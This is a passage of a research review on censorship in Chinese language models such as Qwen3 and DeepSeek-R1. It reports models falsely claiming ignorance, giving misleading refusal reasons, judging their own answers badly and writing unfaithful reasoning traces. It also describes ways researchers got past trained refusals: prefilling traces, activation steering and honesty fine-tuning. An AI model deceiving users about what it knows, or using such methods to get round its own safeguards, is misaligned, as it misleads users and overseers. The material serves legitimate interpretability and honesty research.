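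The researchers then tried several ways to get more information from the models. Some methods changed the prompt, for example by adding truthful answers to unrelated questions or by putting the question in an unusual format. Others changed the model itself, by training it further to be honest about unrelated subjects or by directly altering its internal signals. The table shows the effect of adding the unrelated answers, one of the two methods they tried on all five models.

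| Model | Honesty score, ordinary | Honesty score with added examples | Facts supplied over ten answers, ordinary | Facts supplied over ten answers with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 66.1 | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 25.8 | 27% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 26% | 92% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 74.6 | 41% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 50.5 | 40% | 67% |
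| GPT-4.1 mini (for comparison) | 94.0 | Not tested | 98% | Not tested |

Other methods worked better for some models. An unusual prompt format raised the scores of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, to 82.6 and Qwen3.5-397B to 75.6. Further training on honesty raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score to 40.2, and the share of facts it supplied over ten answers rose from 27% to 73%. The share it never mentioned, correctly or incorrectly, fell from 30% to 7%.

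The examples and the training material did not cover the sensitive subjects, so the models must have learned the missing facts earlier. Ignorance therefore does not explain most of the omissions, even those of the small Qwen model, whose ordinary answers make it look badly informed.

Telling a model to be truthful achieved little. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 42.8 to 52.3 and the smaller model's from 17.2 to 19.8. The smaller model's refusal rate also doubled, to 35%. A user who asks for the truth and gets another refusal learns almost nothing about what the model knows.

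Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of their best methods have little to do with honesty and mainly disrupt the models' habit of withholding information. Qwen3-32B also became more accurate when the added examples were random chat. Training on a standard collection of chat answers helped too, but training on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions did not. The standard answers may have moved the models towards a more Western outlook. That could change a model's tone or its opinion of the Communist Party, but it would not teach the model facts such as the date of an arrest.

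No method got rid of the false answers completely.

### Limits of the figures

The choice of questions affects all these rates. In the first round, the researchers scored a false answer as 0, a refusal as 50 and a correct answer as 100, then kept the questions with the lowest averages. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would average 50 and be dropped in favour of one that drew mostly false answers. The test therefore favours subjects the model answers, often incorrectly, over those it refuses to discuss.

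Casademunt and colleagues made this choice deliberately. They write that the model would have scored much worse if they had picked questions it always refused. But a question that produces both true and false answers is more useful for showing that the model learned the facts. Because of this selection, neither the 6% refusal rate nor the score of 42.8 represents how Qwen3-32B handles questions about China in general. It gave more accurate answers to the 860 questions that the researchers left out.

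They selected the questions using only Qwen3-32B, so the other models' lower scores don't come from picking those models' worst answers. They considered a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 but dropped it because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1. This agrees with what Naseh and colleagues found for distilled models.

The evidence that chatbots know the answer when they say "I don't know" is indirect. The study shows that the models learned a great deal about subjects on which chatbots claim ignorance. But Gemini 3 Flash counted any answer without information as a refusal, and nobody separated the refusals that claimed ignorance from those that mentioned harm or the law. Direct evidence would require finding a model that says it has no information on one attempt and gives the fact on the next. Casademunt and colleagues published their transcripts, which may contain such cases.

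Nor does the study cover Spark or Baidu's ERNIE, so it cannot show whether Spark had learned about 4 June 1989.

Some published answers do show ignorance. When the researchers used various methods to make Qwen3-32B more open about Liu Xiaobo's family, it sometimes correctly named his wife as Liu Xia, but at other times it called her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie or Zhao Weigui. It also said that he won the Nobel Prize for literature, rather than the peace prize, and that he died in 2021, rather than 2017. These mistakes don't benefit Beijing, and they vary from answer to answer, as guesses do. Without those methods, the model's false statements about the family were much more uniform, and they all favoured the government.

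The model had evidently learned the outline of the case but not all the details. An answer expressing uncertainty about the wife's name would have been reasonable, but one claiming to have no information about how the state treated her would have been false.

### How well the models judge their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the two Qwen3 models could tell their false answers from their true ones. They labelled one of the models' ordinary answers truthful if it scored above 50, mentioned more than half of the reference facts and contradicted none. They labelled it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They left out mixed cases, which people might also disagree about.

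Each model then judged its own answers in two ways. In the first, the researchers presented the answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the second, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same answers for comparison.

The last column of the table gives the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers it flags and the share of truthful answers it accepts. Guessing would give 50%.

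| Answers by | Judge | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, as if judging another model | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, in the same conversation | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Itself, as if judging another model | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
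| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Itself, in the same conversation | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |

When the answer appeared to come from another model, Qwen3-32B did almost as well as the uncensored judge. The smaller model was 13 points behind. It caught nearly all of its untruthful answers but also rejected 29% of its truthful ones. That 29% has a wide margin of error because the model had given few truthful answers.

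A model can thus write that the Chinese government has always protected Uyghur culture, then mark the same sentence as unreliable when it is presented as someone else's work. This is further evidence that the models don't simply lack the facts, but it is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest, because the prompt asked about bias and evasion as well as factual errors. A judge with no knowledge of the case may still flag an answer for its style if it is full of phrases about national unity and handling matters "in accordance with the law". Some of the answers labelled untruthful also contained no false statements and only left facts out.

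The researchers also tried a probe, a simple classifier that needs less computation than the other detector and uses the model's internal activity instead of its words. They trained it on pairs of identical statements, such as one that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In each pair, one statement followed an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 71.3% on Qwen3-32B's answers about China and 82.7% on the smaller model's.

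Casademunt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models internally represent whether their censored statements are true, though their own checks give some reason for doubt. The same probes barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions about common misconceptions, scoring 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were better at detecting when a model was playing a deceptive role. The probes may be detecting something about how a model writes when it misleads, which need not depend on whether a particular statement is true.

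*Telling FIBS* (2026), a later study of probes, also uses questions about subjects censored in China. It has an AI judge label the answers as truthful or deceptive and discards the refusals. Discarding refusals makes sense for a study of deception, but it leaves out the answers in which a chatbot would claim not to know.

### Admitting a false answer and explaining it

The results from the same conversation most closely reflect what happens when a user challenges a chatbot. Qwen3-32B admitted a fault after 78% of its untruthful answers, but also after 27% of its truthful ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking admitted a fault after only about a fifth of its untruthful answers but half of its truthful ones, so its admissions were worse than chance at identifying untruthful answers.

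Casademunt and colleagues call this result surprising but do not explain it. The training that produced the official answer may also lead the model to defend it. The model may apologize for a frank answer about Tibet because that answer differs from what it usually writes. The small number of truthful answers makes the exact figure uncertain, but this model's statements about its own answers were very unreliable.

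Training the models to admit faults did not solve the problem. The researchers trained both models on conversations in which an assistant gives an honest account of its previous answer. The accuracy of the smaller model's admissions rose to 63.1%. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 75.3% to 61.1%, mainly because the trained version admitted to faults in 55% of the truthful answers. An admission partly reflects how readily the model admits faults in general.

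Even an accurate admission doesn't show why a model said something false. A model can make a false statement about Xinjiang because its developer rewarded the official line, its system prompt required it, it learned from state media, or it mixed up two events. The statement may read the same in each case. A judge can flag it without knowing the cause, either by comparing it with the facts the judge has learned or by noticing that it reads like propaganda.

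GPT-4.1 mini did this better than either Qwen model, although it had no part in writing the answers and no access to Qwen's weights or training. Success at the task therefore cannot show that a model has insight into its own motives. The follow-up question in the confession test also covered only whether the last answer was wrong or biased, not why, and the models could know only a limited amount about their training in any case.

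### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for withheld facts by changing a model's internal activity and examining its output. As a language model processes a question, each layer turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. Qwen3-8B uses 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer, so each list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

A direction in this space is a particular combination of changes to the numbers. To find one for political sensitivity, Frank gave each model 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet and 24 matching questions on subjects that China does not censor. He averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the ordinary average from the sensitive one. The result points from ordinary questions towards sensitive ones. The further a new question's activations lie in that direction, the more they resemble the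 sensitive group's.

Such a signal is easy to overinterpret. Frank trained a probe to separate the two groups, and it was 100% accurate in all nine models he tested. But the same kind of probe also perfectly separated food from technology, and even groups he had put together at random. With 48 questions and thousands of dimensions, there is nearly always some way to divide the points. He therefore trained the probe on five sensitive subjects and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% in the eight models for which he reports results, but fell to about 50% for the random groups.

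These models do seem to represent political sensitivity as something more general than a list of names, though the test is small, with only one sensitive question about Hong Kong and one about Covid. Models that represent it can still answer differently. A probe detected the sensitive subjects well in both Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, which is made by the Chinese company Zhipu. But according to *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a companion to Frank's study, the human review in his study found propaganda in 94% of Qwen's Chinese answers and accurate information in 88% of GLM's.

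To test whether the signal affects the answer, Frank altered it in four models. His formula is

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

where h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to a length of one, and h·v measures how far the activations extend along it. The number α sets the strength of the change. If α is 1, the formula removes the signal exactly and leaves everything else alone.

In practice, Frank used larger values. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals remained at a strength of 2 and none at 8, while at 20 the text began to lose coherence. By the published formula, a strength of 8 reverses the signal and makes it seven times as large, as if the question were extremely unpolitical. Frank also ran the procedure on sentiment, formality and random directions, and reports that only the political direction produced the effect.

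After the change, three of the four models gave accurate answers to questions they had previously censored. The change added no facts about Tiananmen, so the models must have learned those facts in training. This supports the findings of Casademunt and colleagues, who used quite different methods.

The fourth model stopped censoring but described the wrong historical events in 72% of its answers. Frank concludes that this model's facts and censorship are entangled, so that removing one damages the other. The model may also have known less than the others, or the intervention may have damaged it more. Its wrong answers therefore do not show whether the original model had learned the correct facts.

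Frank measured how closely the political direction matched one for harmful requests, such as those about violence or hacking. A value of 1 would mean that the two are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. In models from three developers, the value was about 0.05. These models therefore represent a question about Tiananmen separately from harmful requests, even when they refuse it as "potentially harmful". In a fourth developer's model, the value reached 0.93 in the early layers, so the two may be hard to tell apart there.

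A blog study from May 2026 tried to explain one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, in more detail. It describes three signals: one tracks whether a question touches on a sensitive Chinese subject, another controls whether the model refuses, and a third controls whether it deflects the question or produces propaganda.

If this description is right, the model first detects the subject, and separate signals then determine how it avoids the question. Claiming ignorance could be one way the model deflects, whether or not it had learned the facts. But the evidence is a blog post, written with the help of AI, about one small model, and no independent group seems to have repeated the work.

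Frank's paper comes closest, although it appeared two months earlier. His probe identified sensitive questions in Qwen3.5-9B with 100% accuracy, which supports the first of the three signals. (The paper lists the model as having 16 layers but reports its best result at layer 24, so at least one of these figures is wrong.) He did not alter the model, so his results provide no evidence about the signals for refusal and propaganda. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses another method to identify a pattern of activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it labels "Chinese government alignment".

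Even a successful replication would apply only to Qwen3.5-9B. Frank found that a direction taken from one model did not work in another, so researchers would have to look for the signals in DeepSeek's and Kimi's models from scratch.

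## What the visible reasoning says and leaves out

If a service displays a model's reasoning trace, users can read it without the weights and mathematics needed to measure the signals inside the model. The trace seems likely to give a franker reason than the reply. For example, a model might write in its trace that it must not discuss June 1989, then tell the user only that it tries to be helpful and harmless.

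Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful when it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful trace can still make sense to a reader. A trace may therefore include facts that the answer omits, yet give no reason, or the wrong reason, for omitting them.

### An audit of 646 censored topics

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces with its answers. They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a site that Naseh and colleagues also used. The Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, they sent the topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API, asking it in Chinese to comment on "this social issue in China". They also sent 20 baseline topics unlikely to worry a Chinese censor, such as global warming, the 9/11 attacks and the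 death of Queen Elizabeth II, and left "in China" out of those prompts.

The audit distinguishes two types of censorship. In Type 1, a "hard refusal", the API returns only an error or a blank, with no trace or answer. In Type 2, "semantic divergence", R1 writes a trace about the topic, but its answer is irrelevant and contains none of the topic's key words.

Type 1 censorship affected 12 topics (1.9%), none of which produced a reasoning trace. For four of them, the API rejected the question with the error "Content Exists Risk", which comes from DeepSeek's server, not the model. For the other eight, the server accepted the question but returned an empty reply, which could be due to a filter or an ordinary fault.

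Type 2 censorship affected 72 topics (11.1%) and was more common for specific events than for general issues. It mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Users could still read these replies, unlike answers that a service deletes from the screen, and might have taken them for simple misunderstandings. Neither type of censorship affected any baseline topic.

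Qiu and colleagues identified Type 2 cases with a relevance score:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the trace) × 100

If the trace contains three words from the topic and the answer repeats one of them, the score is 33. A score of 0 counts as Type 2 censorship. On average, R1 scored lower on the sensitive topics than on the baseline topics, and statistical tests suggest the difference is not due to chance.

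The score is a rough measure, though. Reasoning models often begin a trace by restating the question, so a topic word in the trace may be repeated from the question rather than a fact the model later left out of its answer. An answer that referred to a named protest only as "this incident" would score 0 even if it described the protest accurately. The baseline is also small, at 20 ordinary questions. Even if R1 went off topic on 11% of such questions too, a sample of that size would contain no such case about one time in ten.

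The researchers looked for omissions in R1's answers by giving each of its traces to DeepSeek-V3 and treating V3's reply as the answer R1 should have written. R1 writes both its traces and its final answers, but the researchers understood DeepSeek's technical paper to mean that a base model writes the answers from the traces. This part of the audit therefore compares two models with different post-training.

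V3's replies often included words that R1's answers lacked, such as "government" and "leader" on general issues and "fact" and "transparency" on specific events. R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are among the 500 most common words in the *People's Daily*. This looks like censorship, though some of the difference probably comes from the unusual task. A model that receives a long piece of reasoning may well start reviewing it, and the word most often missing from R1's answers means "review" or "comment". "Dimension", "objective", "suggestion" and "improve", which a reviewer would also use, were high on the lists too.

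The traces may also be censored. About a quarter of the historical topics led to censorship, yet V3's replies on history closely resembled R1's answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1 may have strayed from the question in both its trace and its answer.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* asked R1 ten questions about Taiwan, and R1 failed every one in both languages. Its reasoning traces already contained the official line, along with the statement that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle".

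This reveals slightly more than an answer that presents the position as plain fact, since the trace at least mentions an obligation to convey it. But it does not identify who "we" are or where the obligation comes from, so a user cannot tell from the trace whether a filter, a system prompt or training was responsible.

The audit can't settle that either, because it used DeepSeek's own API. The four errors almost certainly came from a filter. The irrelevant answers more likely came from the model, since none of the filters in the traffic study wrote new answers.

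### Traces that end as soon as they begin

Many refusals come with no reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined this in DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama distilled from R1. When this model refused a question, it usually closed its reasoning trace immediately after opening it, then apologized. The researchers call this "thought suppression".

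In a sample of 300 of the model's replies, balanced between refusals and other replies, 96% of the refusals had an empty reasoning trace. But only 60% of the replies with an empty trace were refusals. If exactly half of the 300 were refusals, about 96 of the 150 other replies also had empty traces. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that followed the Communist Party's position.

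An empty reasoning trace is weak evidence of censorship by itself. The trace may be empty because the model has a ready-made refusal or official-line answer, or because the question was easy.

To test whether an empty reasoning trace causes a refusal, Rager and colleagues forced one on the model for 100 harmless questions it normally answered, on subjects such as chocolate chip cookies and satellite navigation. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the wording did not depend on chance. It refused three questions, including one about types of tea and where they come from.

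The researchers also looked at the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to each possible next token before software converts them into probabilities. They compared the scores for two words at the point where the answer begins. "Sorry" commonly opens this model's refusals, and "Okay" served as a reference. They then divided the gap between the two after an empty trace by the gap after a normal one:

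S = (Sorry − Okay, after an empty trace) ÷ (Sorry − Okay, after a normal trace)

The result was 3.43 ± 1.21. Rager and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as a sign that the empty trace makes a refusal more likely.

If "Sorry" led "Okay" by 1 point after a normal trace and by 3.43 points after an empty one, it would go from about 2.7 times as probable as "Okay" to about 31 times as probable. But if both words were very rare at that point, "Sorry" would still almost never appear, because most answers would begin with some other word. This would explain how the ratio could more than triple while the model still answered 97 of the 100 questions.

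The meaning of the ratio also depends on which word led after a normal trace. If "Okay" led by 1 point after a normal trace and by 3.43 after an empty one, S would have the same value, but "Sorry" would have fallen further behind. The published ratio does not show which word led.

The paper calls the effect of an empty trace on refusals "limited" but also concludes that it "causally influences refusal tendencies". The three refusals are easier to interpret than the ratio, and they suggest that an empty trace mostly accompanies a refusal and seldom causes one, at least on harmless questions. The effect may be larger on political questions that the model answers but is close to refusing, but the experiment did not test these.

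A likely common cause, as the Taiwan experiment suggests, is training on sample refusals that contained no reasoning. The model would learn from them to produce the empty trace and the apology together.

The American company Perplexity trained R1 further to remove the censorship and published the result as R1-1776. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter edition in full precision and in a compressed form, which stores each number less exactly to save memory. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the full-precision version wrote a trace and described the protests. The compressed version produced both an empty trace and the familiar sentence about being designed to be helpful.

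The compressed version refused ten groups of topics, and the full version refused none of them. Perplexity had tested the full version but was running the compressed one in its API. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Perplexity ran the model itself, so DeepSeek's filters could not have caused these refusals. Perplexity's retraining had apparently weakened the old pattern without erasing it, and a small loss of precision was enough to make the model refuse without reasoning again.

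The stated reason for such refusals is harmlessness, but the reasoning trace contains no discussion of harm. Probes of the model's internal signals suggest that it may still detect that a question is politically sensitive. None of this appears in the trace, so a user who opens it learns nothing more about the refusal.

Qiu and colleagues' audit is hard to reconcile with the empty traces that Naseh and colleagues found in R1's censored replies. Apart from the 12 hard refusals, every topic in the audit produced a trace with at least one topic word. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found more censorship because it used distilled models, but Naseh and colleagues mainly tested the full R1. The choice of questions is a better explanation. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored, while Qiu and colleagues asked for comments on a wide range of issues, including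 Covid and the economy. The API may also have run a slightly different version or setup of the model.

### The topics R1 lists and the topics it refuses

Researchers can also ask a model to list what it won't discuss, then check the list against its behaviour. Rager and colleagues first tried this on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data covers 36 kinds of request it should refuse. When the researchers asked Tulu directly what it refuses, its replies covered 28 of them. They found 30 with a longer search, in which they supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue the list.

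Simply asking worked much less well for R1. The researchers tried more than 20 wordings, from "What won't you help with?" to questions about its content policy. R1's replies covered the subjects that most chatbots refuse, such as weapons, fraud, self-harm and sexual content, but not the subjects sensitive to the Communist Party.

R1 listed forbidden topics when the researchers supplied the opening of its reasoning trace, worded as if the model were remembering such a list. The list included Xi Jinping, negative comments about Chinese leaders, sensitive historical events and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The researchers then tested each topic without supplying any of the trace. They had the model write six requests for help with the topic and counted the topic as refused if it declined at least half of them. In the published overview, R1's refused topics include Taiwan, Tibet, human rights,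 protests, censorship and the Chinese political system.

R1's account of its refusals was fairly accurate on crime and safety but left out politics. It may have learned to avoid naming political subjects as well as discussing them. The questions may also have steered it towards subjects such as weapons rather than Tibet, since many referred to safety, ethics or harmful content. But some were neutral, including one about topics it was programmed to avoid.

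Rager and colleagues checked whether the model really refused each topic and discarded those it turned out to discuss. This makes the published list more reliable than the recited one, but they do not report how many topics they discarded for R1, so readers cannot tell how often R1 recited a rule that it does not follow. The method can also miss real restrictions because, as Rager and colleagues point out, a model may refuse a topic every time without being able to name it as forbidden.

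The same distilled model censored very few of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions, but those questions were in English. Many of the entries in R1's list are in Chinese, and the researchers who tested that list used Chinese requests for those entries. They were also searching for refusals, not measuring how common they are.

One entry on the list, which forbids anything that damages the image and interests of the Chinese nation, closely resembles Article 4 of the Interim Measures. R1 could have learned it from the published law. Another entry is a complete apology rather than a topic. In it, the model says it hasn't yet learned to answer the question and offers help with something else. R1 seems to have filled the list with whatever it associates with refusing.

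The compressed version of Perplexity's model listed even more explicit rules, which banned discussing the Communist Party's leadership, mentioning anything that might break Chinese law, and producing content that might undermine the core socialist values. Perplexity had retrained the model to do the opposite of what these rules require, so they must have been left over from its earlier training.

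A model can also recite broader restrictions than it follows. Under the same method, Meta's Llama 3.3 listed politics as a subject it can't provide information about. But according to the paper's overview, it answered questions about Taiwan, human rights and China's political system.

The method goes back to *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025), a post published a few days after R1's release. In English, R1 listed the 1989 protests, Falun Gong, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. In Chinese, it repeated one formula with different endings, forbidding any mention of misconduct by the government, by the party, in policies and laws, and so on.

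The Chinese list reads more like R1 continuing a pattern it has just started than reciting a fixed text. If R1 were reciting, the two lists should be more alike. Rager and Bau call the lists "highly suggestive" but say they do not yet fully understand how the lists relate to the model's behaviour.

### Qwen's rules for China, Kenya and Belgium

In February 2026 Alex Colville used the same approach on Alibaba's Qwen3 for the China Media Project, with a milder question, about China's international reputation. He supplied an opening line in which the model reminded itself of what its fine-tuning had taught it about China. The line ended with the start of a numbered list, which Qwen completed. He then replaced China with three other countries, and also asked about China's reputation for human rights.

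| Question about | Recited rules on tone | Recited rules on content |
|---|---|---|
| China's reputation | Positive and constructive | Focus on achievements; avoid anything negative or critical |
| China's human rights reputation | Positive | Emphasise progress; avoid criticism and direct references to Western countries or standards |
| The United States' reputation | Neutral and objective, without emotional language | Avoid phrases that might read as political statements or promote an ideology |
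| Kenya's and Belgium's reputations | Neutral and objective | Avoid political or sensitive topics |

The lists about China stayed the same when Colville repeated the questions. Qwen's answer about China's reputation was also entirely positive. It praised renewable energy, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's overseas investment programme) and poverty reduction, and claimed that the world views China "increasingly positively". A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that views of China were improving but still broadly negative.

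The list is weak evidence of actual instructions from Alibaba. Colville's opening line assumed that Qwen had learned rules about China, and the number at the end prompted Qwen to list them. A model will usually continue from such an opening whether or not any rules exist. Qwen produced a list for Belgium just as readily, and Alibaba is unlikely to have written special rules for Belgium.

One of the five rules about China's reputation was to write the answer in English. A company has no obvious reason to train a model to discuss China only in English, so Qwen probably took this rule from the language of the question. It may have made up other rules on the spot too, such as the one about using specific examples, which would suit almost any essay.

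The repeated runs don't rule this out. A model given the same opening will often continue it in the same way, because the same words remain the most likely. Qwen could therefore produce a very stable list without having memorised it. The article also doesn't report how many times Colville repeated the questions.

The differences between countries are better evidence. Colville used the same opening for each country, so its assumption that rules existed can't explain why Qwen's rules called for praise of China and neutrality towards Belgium. Something in the weights makes Qwen treat China differently. The cause could be post-training at Alibaba, a large amount of state media in the training text, or both. The list doesn't show which, even though the supplied line mentioned fine-tuning.

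Colville gives more weight to a smaller difference. Qwen's rules for Kenya and Belgium included avoiding political topics. Its rules for the United States omitted this but prohibited anything that might read as a political statement, which is nearly the same restriction. Colville thinks the omission could leave room for criticism of America.

The match between the rules and the answer is also weaker evidence than it seems. Qwen wrote its answer with the list already in its context, so even a made-up rule to stay positive could have produced a positive answer. A fair comparison would need answers that Qwen wrote without the supplied line, and the article does not clearly separate these from the others. But Hirundo's and Nous Research's tests of other Qwen models make it likely that Qwen would have answered positively anyway.

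The recited rules are probably best understood as Qwen's description of how it tends to write about China. They can be roughly accurate even if nobody gave them to Qwen as instructions. Colville himself writes that the method "is still being tested" and that much about it remains unknown.

### Guidelines that nobody supplied

Traces sometimes mention rules even when nobody has supplied their opening words. In one exchange posted online, a user ran a small model distilled from R1 on a home computer and asked what happened in China in 1989. The trace was empty, and the model replied with the sentence about "helpful and harmless responses". The user then asked the same question about Romania, and this time the model wrote in its trace that it had been unable to answer the question about China "because of guidelines".

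The posted session shows no system prompt, so the model had apparently received no guidelines in the conversation. The conversation did include its earlier refusal, and "guidelines" fits that refusal because they are a common reason for an AI assistant to refuse something. But the model gave this explanation only in response to the next question. It wrote no reasoning when it refused, so the later trace can't be a record of what it had considered at the time.

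The explanation in the trace is still closer to the truth than the refusal. DeepSeek's training did give R1 something like a rule about June 1989, and the distilled model seems to have inherited it. The refusal described the model as designed to be harmless and didn't mention a restriction. The trace did mention one, but it left out China's government, DeepSeek and the training.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics* gives an example of an ordinary refusal with a more direct trace. The trace contains a reminder not to discuss sensitive topics, but the reply tells the user that the model isn't sure how to approach this type of question yet. The trace therefore exposes the claim of inability as false. The example is far from typical, since nearly all the refusals that the researchers counted had empty traces. It may also combine output from more than one source, because the reply matches a message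 that DeepSeek's own service displayed in January 2025.

### Testing whether a trace drives the answer

When a trace cites guidelines or the One China principle, researchers still have to find out whether that reasoning affected the answer. One way is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude in which researchers cut the reasoning short, corrupted it or inserted mistakes. How much Claude's answers depended on its reasoning varied a good deal from one task to another.

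*Lie to Me* reports that earlier studies found low rates of faithfulness in both Claude and DeepSeek-R1. It also reports that nobody had systematically compared the many families of open-weight reasoning models, which it set out to do on a large scale. The earlier results are a reason to distrust R1's traces in general, but they don't show that a particular trace about Taiwan is wrong. The problem isn't specific to Chinese models, since Claude has it too.

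The rates depend on the method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive they are to the classifier, the program that decides whether a trace is faithful. This decision would be especially difficult in political cases. Suppose R1 writes that it must convey the One China principle and then does so. One classifier might label the trace faithful because it matches the answer, while another might label it unfaithful because it leaves out the training that produced both.

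Researchers can also alter a trace by supplying its opening, which can have a large effect. When Rager and Bau started R1's trace with a few words suggesting that the model knew about the Tiananmen protests, R1 went on to describe the students' demands, martial law and the deaths. So the content of a trace can change what R1 writes about a forbidden subject. But the added words also pushed the model towards answering, so the result doesn't show that R1's usual reasoning, when there is any, determines its usual answer.

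Researchers can test internal signals more directly by changing their strength. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* set up such a test with 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tibet and media freedom. The nearest equivalent for reasoning traces in research on Chinese censorship is an experiment by Rager and colleagues, who imposed an empty trace, but only on questions about subjects such as cookies and tea.
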